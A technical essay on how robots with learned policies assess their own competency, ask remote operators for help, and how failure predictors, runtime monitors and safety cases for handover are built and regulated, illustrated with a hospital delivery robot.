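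Waymo's remote agents give advice but don't drive. Tesla told Senator Markey's office that its remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 mph. Even at that speed, a car travels about 36 m during an 8-second response.

### Booked sessions and requests for help

With some home robots, the owner decides when a remote operator takes over. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* describes NEO, a $20,000 humanoid from 1X Technologies that could do only basic tasks by itself, such as opening a door. For harder chores, the owner books a session in an app, and an employee in California operates the robot while its ears glow blue. 1X hopes to use data from early customers' homes to make the robot autonomous.

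In scheduled teleoperation, a person controls the robot from the start of the session, and the robot doesn't assess its own competency or raise an alarm. Bookings let the company plan its staffing, so a sudden queue is less likely. The labour cost is high, though: if each home books two hours a day, an operator working eight hours can serve only four homes.

Warehouse robots can instead request help with a single decision. Plus One Robotics, which makes software for parcel-picking robots, has remote workers called crew chiefs who respond when a robot's software can't determine how to pick up an item. One person can support many robots because each answer is short. The person also has ample time to answer, since a parcel in a bin stays where it is and a late answer usually delays work by only a few seconds.

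## When does the robot's assessment of itself go wrong?

An operator relies on the robot to ask for help, and the robot will do so at the right time only if its competency models are accurate. A new building, a worn wheel or a software update can make those models wrong, and some of their errors are present from the start.

### Conditions missing from the offline data

Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, measured how much less accurate a failure predictor is on a disturbance missing from its training data. They ran the VLA OpenVLA on five simulated LIBERO tasks and altered only its camera image. A black rectangle over part of the image cut successes from 57 to 17 in 100 episodes. They trained a predictor on the policy's internal activity in such episodes to recognise the steps shortly before a failure. Its AUROC within failed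 episodes was 0.972, but it fell to 0.689 when they instead shifted the image sideways, as if someone had knocked the camera.

The first figure overstates performance, because the training and test episodes started from the same saved simulator states. The predictor also raised 3.32 warnings per episode when the images were normal. Some may have been justified, since the policy often failed with normal images too. But the policy never failed in 100 episodes with altered colours, so something besides the images probably differed between the sets of runs.

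*EqC* (2026), a method for robots that keep learning, labels runs only by whether the task succeeded, because a policy can succeed even in an unfamiliar scene.

### Blind spots that the policy and the predictor share

Suppose the hospital opens a ward with glass doors, and the training data contained none. The laser beam passes through the glass, so the policy steers straight at the door. The world model learned from the same runs, so it predicts that the robot will drive through the door and arrive on time. The failure predictor uses the policy's internal activity, which looks the same as in an open corridor. An ensemble doesn't help if all its members learned from the same logs.

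When the policy and the predictor share a blind spot, missed failures rise much faster than total failures. If the policy fails in 5% of deliveries and the predictor misses one failure in ten, the robot fails without asking for help in 0.5% of deliveries. If glass doors then cause failures in another 5% of deliveries and the predictor detects none of them, total failures double to 10%, while missed failures rise 11-fold to 5.5%.

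STAC's weakness with consistently wrong policies also appears in *VLA-FAIL* (2026), which combines a similar comparison of successive action plans with a second score. The comparison works well when the robot moves in fast jerks in an unfamiliar situation. The second score tends to catch more failures when the policy endlessly retries the same action or falls back on default actions that don't fit the scene. For example, a robot that repeatedly pushes against a glass door has very consistent plans, so the comparison can miss the failure.

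A check helps most if it uses different data or a different sensor. Sentinel's vision-language model was trained on different data from the policy. Agia reports that Sentinel as a whole detected more than 97% of the failures of one family of policies, in simulation and on real robots. But the vision-language model uses the robot's camera, so a dirty lens can cause errors in both the model and the policy. An ultrasonic sensor would detect glass that the camera misses.

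### Slow wear

Suppose the hospital robot's motors lose 0.5% of their original speed every week. After the first week, a delivery that took 500 seconds takes 2.5 seconds longer, too small a change to notice among the waits for the lift. After 34 weeks it takes 602 seconds and misses the ten-minute limit, but the world model still forecasts a 500-second delivery when the robot leaves the pharmacy.

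Comparing one week with the next would not reveal a gradual slowdown. Recalibrating on recent runs can hide it, because slower runs then count as normal. Developers therefore need to keep the original test runs as a fixed reference.

Some wear is also invisible to the camera. Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026) simulated such wear in *Streaming Failure Forecasting* by reducing the friction of a gripper's fingers or the size of the arm's movements. Worn fingers look normal, so a predictor can react only once the object starts to slip or the policy behaves differently. The study pools wear with changes in light, objects and camera position, and its tests on real-robot data did not include wear.

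### After a policy update

Jadhav and colleagues used 434 recorded runs of four VLAs on real SO-101 arms to test failure predictors. They trained each predictor on ten runs of one task, calibrated it on five more, and later switched to another task without signalling the change to the predictor. The average AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.536, where 0.5 is chance. Each task had its own fine-tuned version of the policy, so the switch also changed the network that supplied the predictor's input. The study therefore can't separate the effect of the new task from that of the new policy. The predictors only scored recordings, so no operator took over.

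Recalibrating the threshold can't undo this loss. If a successful run scores 0.7 and a failed run scores 0.4, any threshold low enough to stop the failed run would also stop the successful one.

| Study | What changed | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SAFE*, simulation | Task | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Mahato and Ren, simulation | Type of image disturbance | 0.972 | 0.689 |
| Jadhav and colleagues, real-robot recordings | Task and policy version | 0.62 | 0.536 |

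The studies define AUROC differently, so their drops are only roughly comparable. *SAFE* trained its predictor on several tasks and kept the same policy, which probably largely explains why its drop was small. Jadhav and colleagues also compared runs only up to the length of the shortest one, so that run length could not give away which runs failed. Without this limit, a score that only counted elapsed time would have caught every failure in one simulated set, with false alarms in about 10% of successes.

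### Checking one prediction with another

The group at Brigham Young University that tracks the assumptions in a robot's software later added a check on the resulting predictions. In the method of Cao, Crandall and Goodrich (2023), in *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment*, the first model predicts success if it puts the chance of success above 50%, and failure otherwise. A second model then estimates the chance that this prediction is correct. It uses four features:

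- the distance between the current readings and the most similar ones in the first model's training data
- the probability that the first model gives to its own prediction
- the time used so far, as a share of the predicted total
- the share of the task that the robot has completed

Suppose the hospital robot predicts a 70% chance of success, but it has covered only 5% of the route and its readings are unlike any in its records. The second model might estimate a 55% chance that the prediction is correct, so the robot could call the operator even though its first forecast looked acceptable.

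The second model is a random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees. The researchers trained it on data that the first model had not used, and tested it on a simulated navigation robot and on data from the real Sawyer arm. They measured calibration error by sorting predictions into ten groups and averaging the gaps between the predicted and observed rates in each group.

| | Navigation: AUROC | Navigation: calibration error | Arm: AUROC | Arm: calibration error |
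|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.916 | 9.2% | 0.774 | 24.4% |
| First model with more training data | 0.985 | 3.9% | 0.886 | 17.1% |
| Second model | 0.939 | 0.7% | 0.948 | 2.6% |

The rise from 0.774 to 0.948 on the arm compares scores for two different tasks. The 0.774 measures how well the first model separates successes from failures, while the 0.948 measures how well the second model separates correct predictions from wrong ones. The calibration results are good, but on the navigation task a standard method that only rescales the first model's probabilities also reached 0.7%. Unlike rescaling, the second model can change the order of the predictions, because it has new information.

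The second model, a forest of decision trees, was also trained offline, so it too can be wrong in new conditions. Decision trees don't extrapolate, so if the current readings are ten times farther from the records than any in the training data, the forest treats them like the farthest ones in that data. The method also needs extra training data and an estimate of task progress, which is hard to define for complex tasks. Nobody has yet shown that it helps operators make better decisions, since the study evaluated it only on recorded data.

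### Auditing a safety certificate at every step

A robot can also check a claim about its safety while it works. Some developers train a barrier certificate, a function B that gives every state a danger value. B must never be negative, must be at least 1 in every unsafe state, and must not rise in expectation from one step to the next. If these conditions hold, the chance that the robot ever becomes unsafe is at most the value of B at the start, so a robot that starts at B = 0.03 would have at most a 3% chance.

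A certificate learned from data may break the last condition, especially after the conditions change. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, test it during each run with a series of imaginary bets that B will rise. The monitor starts with a wealth of 1 and updates it after every step:

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ · change in B)

The stake λ depends only on earlier steps. It grows when B has recently been rising and drops to zero when B has been falling. It never exceeds 1/B, so the wealth can't become negative. If B rises by 10% at every step and the stake is always the largest allowed, the wealth passes 20 after 32 steps.

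If the certificate is valid, the bets can't make money on average, so the expected wealth never exceeds 1. For a false-alarm limit of 5%, the monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/0.05 = 20. If more than 5% of runs with a valid certificate reached 20 at some point, a gambler who stopped betting at 20 would have an average wealth of more than 0.05 × 20 = 1, which is impossible. The 5% limit therefore covers the whole run, even though the monitor checks the wealth after every step. With a separate 5% test at each step, the chance of a false alarm would grow as the run went on.

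An alarm triggers a protective stop, which sets the motion command to zero and locks the joints with brakes. The researchers tested this with π0.5 on three tabletop tasks, probably in simulation, since all three are standard LIBERO tasks. They added faults such as rotating the policy's commands by 90° or pushing the hand with a constant force. The arm left its permitted workspace in 83 of 180 faulty runs without the stop, and in 19 with it. There were no alarms in runs without faults.

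Most of the remaining exits probably happened too fast for the monitor to prevent. In some, the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had built up. Stopping the arm also doesn't complete the task, so somebody still has to take over. The policy completed 12 of the faulty runs without the monitor and 10 with it.

These results come with a weaker guarantee than the basic method's. To catch faults sooner, the researchers lowered the alarm level early in each run, which raised the limit on false alarms from 10% to about 27%. With a constant alarm level, which keeps the 10% limit, 40 runs left the workspace instead of 19.

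The audit tests the certificate rather than predicting failure, so a robot can safely deliver medicines to the wrong ward without triggering an alarm. The wealth also resets to 1 at the start of every run, so slow wear that produces only a little evidence in each delivery may never trigger one.

### Should the failure predictor keep learning?

If conditions keep changing, developers could update the predictor as the robot runs. Jadhav and colleagues' system refits only the predictor's last layer after every run, based on whether the run succeeded. A penalty keeps that layer close to its offline values until the system has recorded enough outcomes.

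On the real-robot recordings, this raised the AUROC after a switch from 0.536 to 0.656. In simulation, it beat the frozen predictor on four of five test sets, by 0.021 to 0.050, and was slightly worse on the fifth. The simulated comparison leaves out the first 20 runs after each change, when an operator would most need a reliable alarm.

Learning from outcomes becomes harder when people respond to the alarms. The recorded runs all continued without an operator, so their labels were clear, but a run has no clear label if an operator steps in. Labelling such runs as successes would train the predictor not to raise an alarm when the robot needs help, and labelling them as failures would count false alarms as correct.

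### Learning how much autonomy people allow

A robot can instead learn from the operator's reactions. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot with four levels of autonomy. At the lowest, a person performs the action. At the second, the robot asks for approval before it acts. At the third, it acts while a person watches and is ready to override it, and at the highest, it acts with nobody watching. The robot learns from approvals, refusals and overrides how people are likely to react in each situation, and it plans with the level that has the lowest overall cost. It must ask a person before trying a level that its current rules forbid.

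In this work, "competence" means the optimal level of autonomy for a robot that knows exactly how its supervisor reacts, so it depends on both the robot and the supervisor. A supervisor who underestimates the robot makes it less competent in this sense, regardless of its chance of success.

A delivery robot on a simulated campus had to handle road crossings and doors. In the first episode, it asked for approval for 46% of its actions. By episode 150, after about 275 reactions in total, it left 12.5% of actions to a person and performed the rest unsupervised. By then it had found the best level of autonomy in nearly all the states it could still reach, and in about 90% of all states. The researchers left tests with real people for later.

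They also prove that the robot will eventually find the best level everywhere, whatever reactions it expects at the start. The proof needs several assumptions:

- The robot keeps meeting every combination of situation and action.
- The person reacts consistently, apart from a little noise, and by rules that eventually stop changing.
- The robot can move from its starting level to the best one through levels that the person is willing to allow.

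The second assumption is less likely to hold when wear or policy updates change the robot, because a sensible supervisor's reactions should change too. People also misjudge robots. In the experiment with the shape-sorting arm, they tended to withhold corrections that the poorly performing robot needed, and a competence-aware robot would learn from the lack of correction that it may continue. At the highest level, nobody watches the robot, so it receives no more reactions. If its brakes wear out a year later, this method won't prompt it to return to supervision.

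The robot may also lack the information behind a person's reactions. In a follow-up, *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020), a delivery robot judges a crossing only by the number of nearby vehicles, while its supervisor also considers visibility, so the approvals look random to the robot. The method treats such randomness as a sign of a missing feature and searches the robot's other sensor data for one that explains it. If people refuse half of the robot's requests to open a door, adding the door's size may show that they approve every light door and refuse every heavy one. The method cannot find a missing feature that none of the robot's sensors measure.

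Burghouts, Huizing and Neerincx (2020), in *Robotic self-assessment of competence*, apply a simpler rule to unfamiliar places. A neural network turns each camera image into a list of numbers, and the robot finds the distance D to the nearest place it remembers:

P(known) = exp(−D²/S²)

The researchers set S so that a typical pair of neighbouring images in a large photo collection gives a value of 0.5. A pair twice as far apart gives 0.06. If the value is too low, the robot asks a person whether it is competent there and stores the answer. The researchers demonstrated this on images a robot had recorded in an office building, where the task was to find people. The person answered "competent" for a corridor and "not competent" for a lab where desks and chairs hid people. On a second trip along the same route, the robot needed no further answers.

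The robot applies each of the person's answers to every place that looks similar, so a wrong answer affects its assessment of all of them. The stored answers also describe the robot as it was when the person gave them. After a policy update, the robot may be able to find people in the lab, but it would still report that it can't.

### Training the policy during deployment

Learning can go further and change the policy itself, as Gu, Wei and colleagues (2026) showed in *Training in Deployment* on a real two-armed robot with four tasks, including folding a towel and inserting a screwdriver bit. An operator watched and took over when needed, so the robot didn't have to recognise its own failures. The system trained on both the operator's and the policy's actions, labelled by source. It produced a new version of the policy after every five successful episodes and installed it only between episodes.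 Each task took less than an hour, with training on eight high-end processors.

The policy improved on all four tasks. During bit insertion, the operator controlled the robot less than 4% of the time. The system shows that a robot can adapt to new conditions within a single session, but calibrated requests for help would be very hard to add. Calibrating a threshold for a 5% false-alarm target requires at least 19 successful runs of the same policy, and each version is due for replacement after five. The system also discards failed episodes, the data a failure predictor needs most.

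A fixed system has the opposite weakness. Its policy stays the same after testing, but the building may change, so the test results may no longer apply.

### Updates in stages

Developers can collect data all the time and still release changes only occasionally:

1. Keep the policy, models and thresholds fixed while the robots work, and log every run.
2. Retrain offline on the old and new data together.
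3. Repeat the original tests and add the new conditions, such as glass doors and wet floors.
4. Recalibrate on runs of the new version that played no part in its training.
5. Install it on one robot first, and keep the old version ready in case it does worse.

The evidence suggests that delaying training reduces accuracy only slightly. Gu and colleagues compared their system, which trains continuously, with one that kept the policy fixed during collection and trained it afterwards with the same number of updates. Out of 20 attempts per task, the continuously trained policy completed one more on each of two tasks, two more on a third, and the same number on the fourth. Jadhav and colleagues found that retraining failure predictors between rounds gave an AUROC of 0.625 on the real-robot recordings, achieving about three quarters of the gain from updating after every run.

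Recalibration remains the expensive step, because each release needs a new set of successful runs without help.

Between releases, the robot could still become more cautious on its own. After several surprises on a wet floor, it could immediately lower its alarm threshold there, but raise it again only with the next tested release. This would protect patients sooner, but the operator would get more false alarms in the meantime.

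## How is a safety case built on handing over to a person?

Before the hospital lets the delivery robot work among patients, somebody has to argue that the policy, the failure predictor, the brakes and the operator are acceptably safe together. In *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) describe a University of York method for building this argument, called a safety case. They divide it into two claims, that the robot is safe in the conditions its developers designed it for and that it stays safe if it leaves them. Handover matters mostly outside those conditions, whether the robot leaves them by accident or an operator has planned to drive it there.

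### The claims and what would defeat them

For the hospital robot, the argument needs at least seven claims.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Objection that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The developers have defined the operating conditions | A list of wards, floors, lighting and loads, checked against the real building | The hospital has opened a ward with glass doors that isn't on the list |
| The robot detects most situations beyond its competency | The share of failures that raise an alarm in new test runs | The test failures were too similar to those in the training data |
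| It detects them in time | The time from alarm to harm in each test failure | The alarm comes only after the robot has hit the bed |
| It stays safe while it waits | Braking tests on dry and wet floors, and a map of safe stopping places | The robot stops in a lift doorway and blocks a patient |
| The operator usually resolves the situation | Trials with ordinary operators at their normal workload | The operators in the trials knew that an alarm was coming |
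| Handovers add little risk | The results of handovers after false alarms | Operators spoil deliveries that were going well |
| The developers control changes | A record of versions, and new tests after each update | The evidence describes last year's policy |

The robot can't observe all of its operating conditions directly. For example, it has to infer that a floor is wet from scattered laser readings or slipping wheels. Hawkins and colleagues accept such indirect measurements if developers leave a margin. In one example, a drone can fly safely in steady winds below 15 km/h but treats 12 km/h as its limit, because its readings may be late or inaccurate.

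The policy can also fail in familiar conditions, so the evidence for detection has to cover failures both inside and outside the defined ones.

Developers using the York method also treat every change of control as a possible hazard. They list the ways a robot can move between autonomous and human control, inside and outside its operating conditions, and work out how each could go wrong. If the operator steers the hospital robot past the folded beds and gives control back while the floor is still wet, the robot is again driving itself outside its operating conditions. Hawkins and colleagues say this transition should never happen. To prevent it, the robot could wait to take back control until it has been on a dry floor for several seconds. The delay would also stop control from passing back and forth at every puddle.

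Hawkins and colleagues accept that carrying on autonomously may be the safest option when nobody is free to take over, so the claim that the robot can wait safely can't always depend on it stopping. They also warn that it may become unclear whether the person or the robot is in control, and that operators who rarely take over can lose their skills. Trials with freshly trained operators wouldn't reveal that loss of skill.

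### From the claims to a risk figure

Suppose 2% of deliveries exceed the robot's competency and would end badly without help. The robot misses 10% of these, and 5% of the handovers in the rest fail. The share of all deliveries that end badly is:

risk = q · m + q · (1 − m) · h

Here q is the share of deliveries beyond the robot's competency, m is the share of those that the robot fails to detect, and h is the share of handovers that fail. With these figures, the risk is 0.02 × 0.10 + 0.02 × 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.0029, or 0.29%.

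| | Missed failures | Failed handovers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No handover | 2.00% | – | 2.00% |
| 10% missed, 5% of handovers fail | 0.20% | 0.09% | 0.29% |
| 10% missed, half of handovers fail because alarms come late | 0.20% | 0.90% | 1.10% |
| None missed, half of handovers fail because alarms come late | 0 | 1.00% | 1.00% |

In a hospital with 1,000 robot deliveries a day, late alarms would raise the number of bad outcomes from about 3 to 11. Detecting every failure would then help very little, because most of the harm would come from alarms that arrive too late for a person to act on. Developers can account for this by counting a late alarm as a missed failure from the start.

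The formula leaves out harm from unnecessary handovers. If the robot raises a false alarm in 5% of good deliveries and the operator spoils one in 100 of those, the risk rises by about 0.05 percentage points. If it raises a false alarm in 35% of good deliveries, as the most sensitive version of FIPER's stricter rule did in tests, the risk rises by 0.34 points, which is more than all the other risk in the 0.29% case.

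"Ending badly" also needs a precise definition. The robot fails to achieve its stated outcome whether it delivers a box of painkillers late or collides with a patient, but a hospital may accept three late boxes a day and no collisions. The safety case therefore needs a separate calculation for each kind of harm.

### The independence hidden in the calculation

The formula is exact if the developers measure all three rates on the same deliveries. In practice they may take m from recorded runs and h from a trial in which operators respond to staged alarms. Multiplying these figures assumes that the situations in the trial are as easy to resolve as the ones the robot detects in the hospital.

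Suppose three quarters of the detected situations develop slowly, like a blocked corridor, and 5% of their handovers fail. The rest develop quickly, and 80% of their handovers fail. Overall, about 24% of handovers fail and the risk is 0.63%. If the operator trial included only blocked corridors, the developers would report a risk of 0.29%.

The robot and the operator can also fail for the same reason. A dirty camera lens may delay the alarm and blur the picture that the operator uses to steer. The calculation uses the same handover failure rate for every delivery, although a power cut or a flooded floor could make 20 robots need help at once. Most of the failures behind an annual average of 0.29% could therefore happen in a single afternoon.

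Finally, m is an average over the failures that occurred in the tests. A shared blind spot, such as the glass doors, raises q and m together.

### How many failures a test needs

Suppose the predictor detects all n failures in a test. If it really missed 10% of failures, the chance of this result would be 0.9ⁿ. For 29 failures:

0.9²⁹ = 0.047

This is below 5%, so the developers can claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 10%. With 28 failures the chance is 5.2%, which is slightly too high.

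If the policy fails in 2% of runs, collecting 29 failures takes about 29/0.02 = 1,450 runs. At ten minutes each, that is ten days of driving without a break. But 1,450 runs will produce fewer than 29 failures almost half the time, so developers need about 1,900 runs to be 95% sure of collecting enough.

| Claim with 95% confidence | Failures needed | Average number of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate below 10%, with none missed | 29 | 1,450 |
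| Miss rate below 10%, with one missed | 46 | 2,300 |
| Miss rate below 5%, with none missed | 59 | 2,950 |
| Miss rate below 1%, with none missed | 299 | 14,950 |

A good predictor can easily fail such a test. If its true miss rate is 5%, half the permitted rate, it has only a 23% chance of detecting all 29 failures. A better policy also makes the test longer. If the policy fails in 0.2% of runs instead of 2%, the developers need about 14,500 runs to see 29 failures.

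These runs have to continue after an alarm, which developers can't allow around patients. They therefore need an empty corridor with soft obstacles, and the results may not carry over to a busy corridor.

The miss rate is also only one of the three rates in the formula. If the developers establish each with 95% confidence, the chance that all three claims are correct could be as low as 85%.

Developers could instead test the whole system, including the operator, and count the deliveries that end badly. To claim a risk below 0.29% with 95% confidence, they need 1,032 deliveries with no bad endings. This takes fewer runs than testing the predictor alone, and the result reflects any links between late alarms, poor pictures and busy operators. But a system with half the permitted risk would pass the test only 22% of the time. Developers would also have to run the deliveries in the real hospital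 at a normal workload, with real consequences if the system failed.

### How far simulated failures can help

A simulator can produce 29 failures in an afternoon without injuring anyone. The York guidance accepts simulation results as evidence that a robot recognises the limits of its operating conditions, because physical tests can only sample a complex boundary. But the 95% confidence holds only if the simulated failures occur in the same proportions as real ones and give the predictor the same kind of input.

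Suppose the simulator reproduces the causes of 80% of the hospital's failures, and the developers have shown that the predictor misses fewer than 10% of these. The other 20% come from causes that nobody simulated. In the worst case, the predictor misses all of them, and the overall miss rate is:

0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 100% = 28%

The risk then rises from 0.29% to 0.63%. More simulated runs can tighten the 10% figure but can't reduce the 20%. The worst case is plausible, since Mahato and Ren's predictor became much less accurate when they disturbed the camera image in a way that the predictor's training had not included.

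Developers can also stage failures in the real building by wetting the floor, folding beds against the wall or covering part of the camera. If half of these runs fail, 58 runs are enough to collect 29 failures. Staged runs have real sensors and real friction, but they too include only the causes somebody thought of. A predictor can also have a low miss rate across a mixture of staged failures and still miss most failures from one cause. To claim a miss rate below 10% for each of five causes, with 95% confidence in each claim, the developers need 29 failures per cause, or 145 in total.

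Developers still need failures that nobody staged as a check. If the hospital records ten such failures during a supervised trial and the predictor detects them all, the developers can rule out a miss rate above 26% with 95% confidence. That limit is weak, but the failures can also show whether the simulator's list of causes is complete. If three of the ten have causes that the simulator lacks, the developers should not claim that the simulator covers 80% of failures.

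Simulation is more convincing for claims that depend on well-understood physics. Engineers can measure the friction of a wet floor, put it into a braking simulation and check the simulated stopping distance against a few real tests. They have no comparable way to calculate how a neural network will respond to an unfamiliar door.

### What the established methods require

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) covers individual components that use machine learning. Developers set safety requirements for the component, then justify its data, training, test results and installation. The hospital robot's failure predictor is such a component, so it needs its own argument in addition to the policy's. A miss rate below 10% could be one of its requirements. The developers would then have to show that the failures used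 to test the predictor are representative of those in the hospital and were not used in training.

SACE places these components in an argument about the whole robot, but it leaves important parts of a handover case to other methods. It covers only work done before deployment, so it doesn't include the later monitoring that keeps evidence current. It concentrates on a single robot, while the hospital's operator supervises several. It also assumes that someone has already decided what "sufficiently safe" means. Hawkins and colleagues point out that the people who accept a risk are often not the ones who bear it. In the hospital, the developers and managers might accept the 0.29%, while the patients in the corridor bear the risk.

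UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, also requires a safety case of claims, arguments and evidence. UL Standards & Engagement explains that the case should cover how fallback behaviour responds, what timing it assumes, and what tests, simulations or field data support it. Underwriters Laboratories acknowledges that the standard sets no pass mark and no acceptable level of risk, so a developer who follows it closely still has to persuade somebody that 0.29% is low enough.

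UL 4600, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), also fits a handover argument poorly. Its scope is vehicles that operate without human supervision, where nobody is expected to intervene in normal operation. If a robot needs a person in one delivery out of 50, its developers would find it hard to argue that those interventions are outside normal operation.

ASTM's aviation standard, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), describes run-time assurance, which engineers can use when they can't fully verify a complex function during design. If the function works incorrectly or drives the aircraft towards an unsafe state, a monitor disconnects it and starts a recovery function, as in the Simplex architecture.

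The ASTM standard lets engineers put an unverified policy in an aircraft, but the monitor and the recovery function must reach the level of assurance that a safety assessment demands. In the hospital robot, the rule that makes it brake when an obstacle comes too close could probably meet such a requirement. This would be much harder for the learned failure predictor, because it is no easier to inspect than the policy.

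### The European rules in late 2026

The hospital robot would probably count as machinery under European Union law. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces the current directive on 20 January 2027. It requires manufacturers to assess and reduce risks, and much of the evidence in a safety case would serve that purpose.

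The Regulation has rules for mobile machines that work without an operator's constant involvement. Where relevant, they must have a supervisory function that sends information to a remote person, and they must not be able to operate when that function is inactive. The function must alert the supervisor to unforeseen or dangerous situations, present or impending, that require intervention. This comes close to legally requiring the robot to ask for help, although the Regulation doesn't specify how many such situations the robot may miss.

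Through this function, a supervisor may only start the machine, stop it, or move it to a safe position and state. The supervisor must be able to see the area where it moves, directly or through a camera. Moving the hospital robot to a safe spot by the wall would be allowed, but steering it past the beds to continue its delivery seems to go beyond this, so the developers would probably have to provide a separate remote-control mode for it. Under the Regulation, a person who guides a machine remotely is a driver, and a remote-controlled machine must stop automatically if the driver loses control or an expected signal doesn't arrive in time.

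The most important rule for the safety case is that the machine must perform its safety functions by itself, even while carrying out a supervisor's orders. Unless it works in an enclosed zone, it needs devices that detect people and obstacles. A lost wireless connection must not create a hazard. The developers therefore can't rely on the remote supervisor to prevent collisions.

The Regulation also forbids the machine or its operators to change settings or rules after deployment if this could create a hazard, including while the machine is learning. Manufacturers must make it possible to keep records of safety-software versions for five years. For machines with self-evolving behaviour, data on the decisions of software-based safety systems must be kept for one year. A failure predictor that retrains after every delivery would have to stay within limits the manufacturer set in the risk assessment.

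Safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning must undergo a special conformity assessment involving an independent body. The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers a predictor that stopped learning before deployment. The predictor may not be a safety component if its alarms only help medicines arrive on time. But if the developers claim that its alarms prevent injuries, it performs a safety function and they should expect stricter scrutiny.

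The EU's AI Act, which sets rules for AI systems according to their risk, covers human oversight in Article 14. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that, under this article, the people who oversee a high-risk system should understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and be able to override or stop it. They should also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much.

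Article 14 will not apply directly to most robots that count as machinery. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where only a few of the Act's provisions apply. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The amendment also postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules, including Article 14, to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. As of October 2026, the hospital robot's developers therefore know roughly what oversight rules to expect, but not their final wording.

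Awareness of automation bias may be hard to turn into a useful requirement. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the Act's focus on the companies that provide AI systems, because a system's design and the context of its use can also cause the bias. For example, the robot's manufacturer can warn operators not to trust high confidence scores blindly, but the hospital decides whether each operator supervises five robots or 50. An operator supervising 50 robots may have no time to check the scores and so have to trust them.

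Industrial robots also have their own international standard, ISO 10218, which was revised in 2025. One part covers the robot and the other its installation and use. The new edition specifies requirements for safety functions in more detail than the 2011 edition and includes guidance on robots that share a workspace with people. The standard is only for industrial robots, so it wouldn't cover the delivery robot among patients. A factory arm with a learned policy would still need protective stops and other safety functions that work whatever action the policy chooses.

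### Does handover solve the problem or move it?

Supporters of monitoring and handover argue that this approach makes an unverifiable policy acceptable. Nobody can test the policy in every state, but engineers may be able to verify a small monitor and a simple fallback. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) makes this case for aircraft, arguing that the learned component may still behave unexpectedly but the surrounding system keeps that behavior from affecting safety. In the hospital example, a policy that fails in 2% of deliveries has practically no chance of passing the 1,032-delivery test by itself, but the whole system might pass with handover.

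The objection is that handing over only moves the unproven claim to the monitor and the operator. Instead of showing that the policy almost never fails, the developers have to show that a second neural network detects its failures and that a person responds well. The operator may be tired, busy or new to the job. Showing a risk below 0.29% also takes 1,032 clean test deliveries with or without a handover system.

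I think the safety case depends on which part of the system prevents the harm. Suppose one in ten of the deliveries beyond the robot's competency would end in a collision without intervention. If the failure predictor and the operator were the only protection, and were as reliable for collisions as for other failures, about 29 in 100,000 deliveries would still end in a collision. A simple braking rule that prevented 99 in 100 collisions would reduce that to two in 100,000, even if the predictor detected nothing and the operator never answered.

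The braking rule is also much easier to test. Engineers can drive the robot at a padded obstacle 299 times, and if it stops every time, they can claim with 95% confidence that the rule fails in fewer than 1% of such cases. They can repeat the tests on wet floors and with worn brakes, without waiting for the policy to make a rare mistake. The supporters' argument is therefore convincing for collisions, but it relies on the brakes rather than the handover.

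Braking doesn't prevent every kind of harm. A robot that never comes near an obstacle could still leave medicines on the wrong ward, and a patient could miss a dose or take the wrong drug. If the only protection is a learned predictor and an operator who checks its alarms, the developers need enough real failures and handovers to show that both work. A barcode reader that keeps the medicine drawer locked on the wrong ward would be easier to verify.
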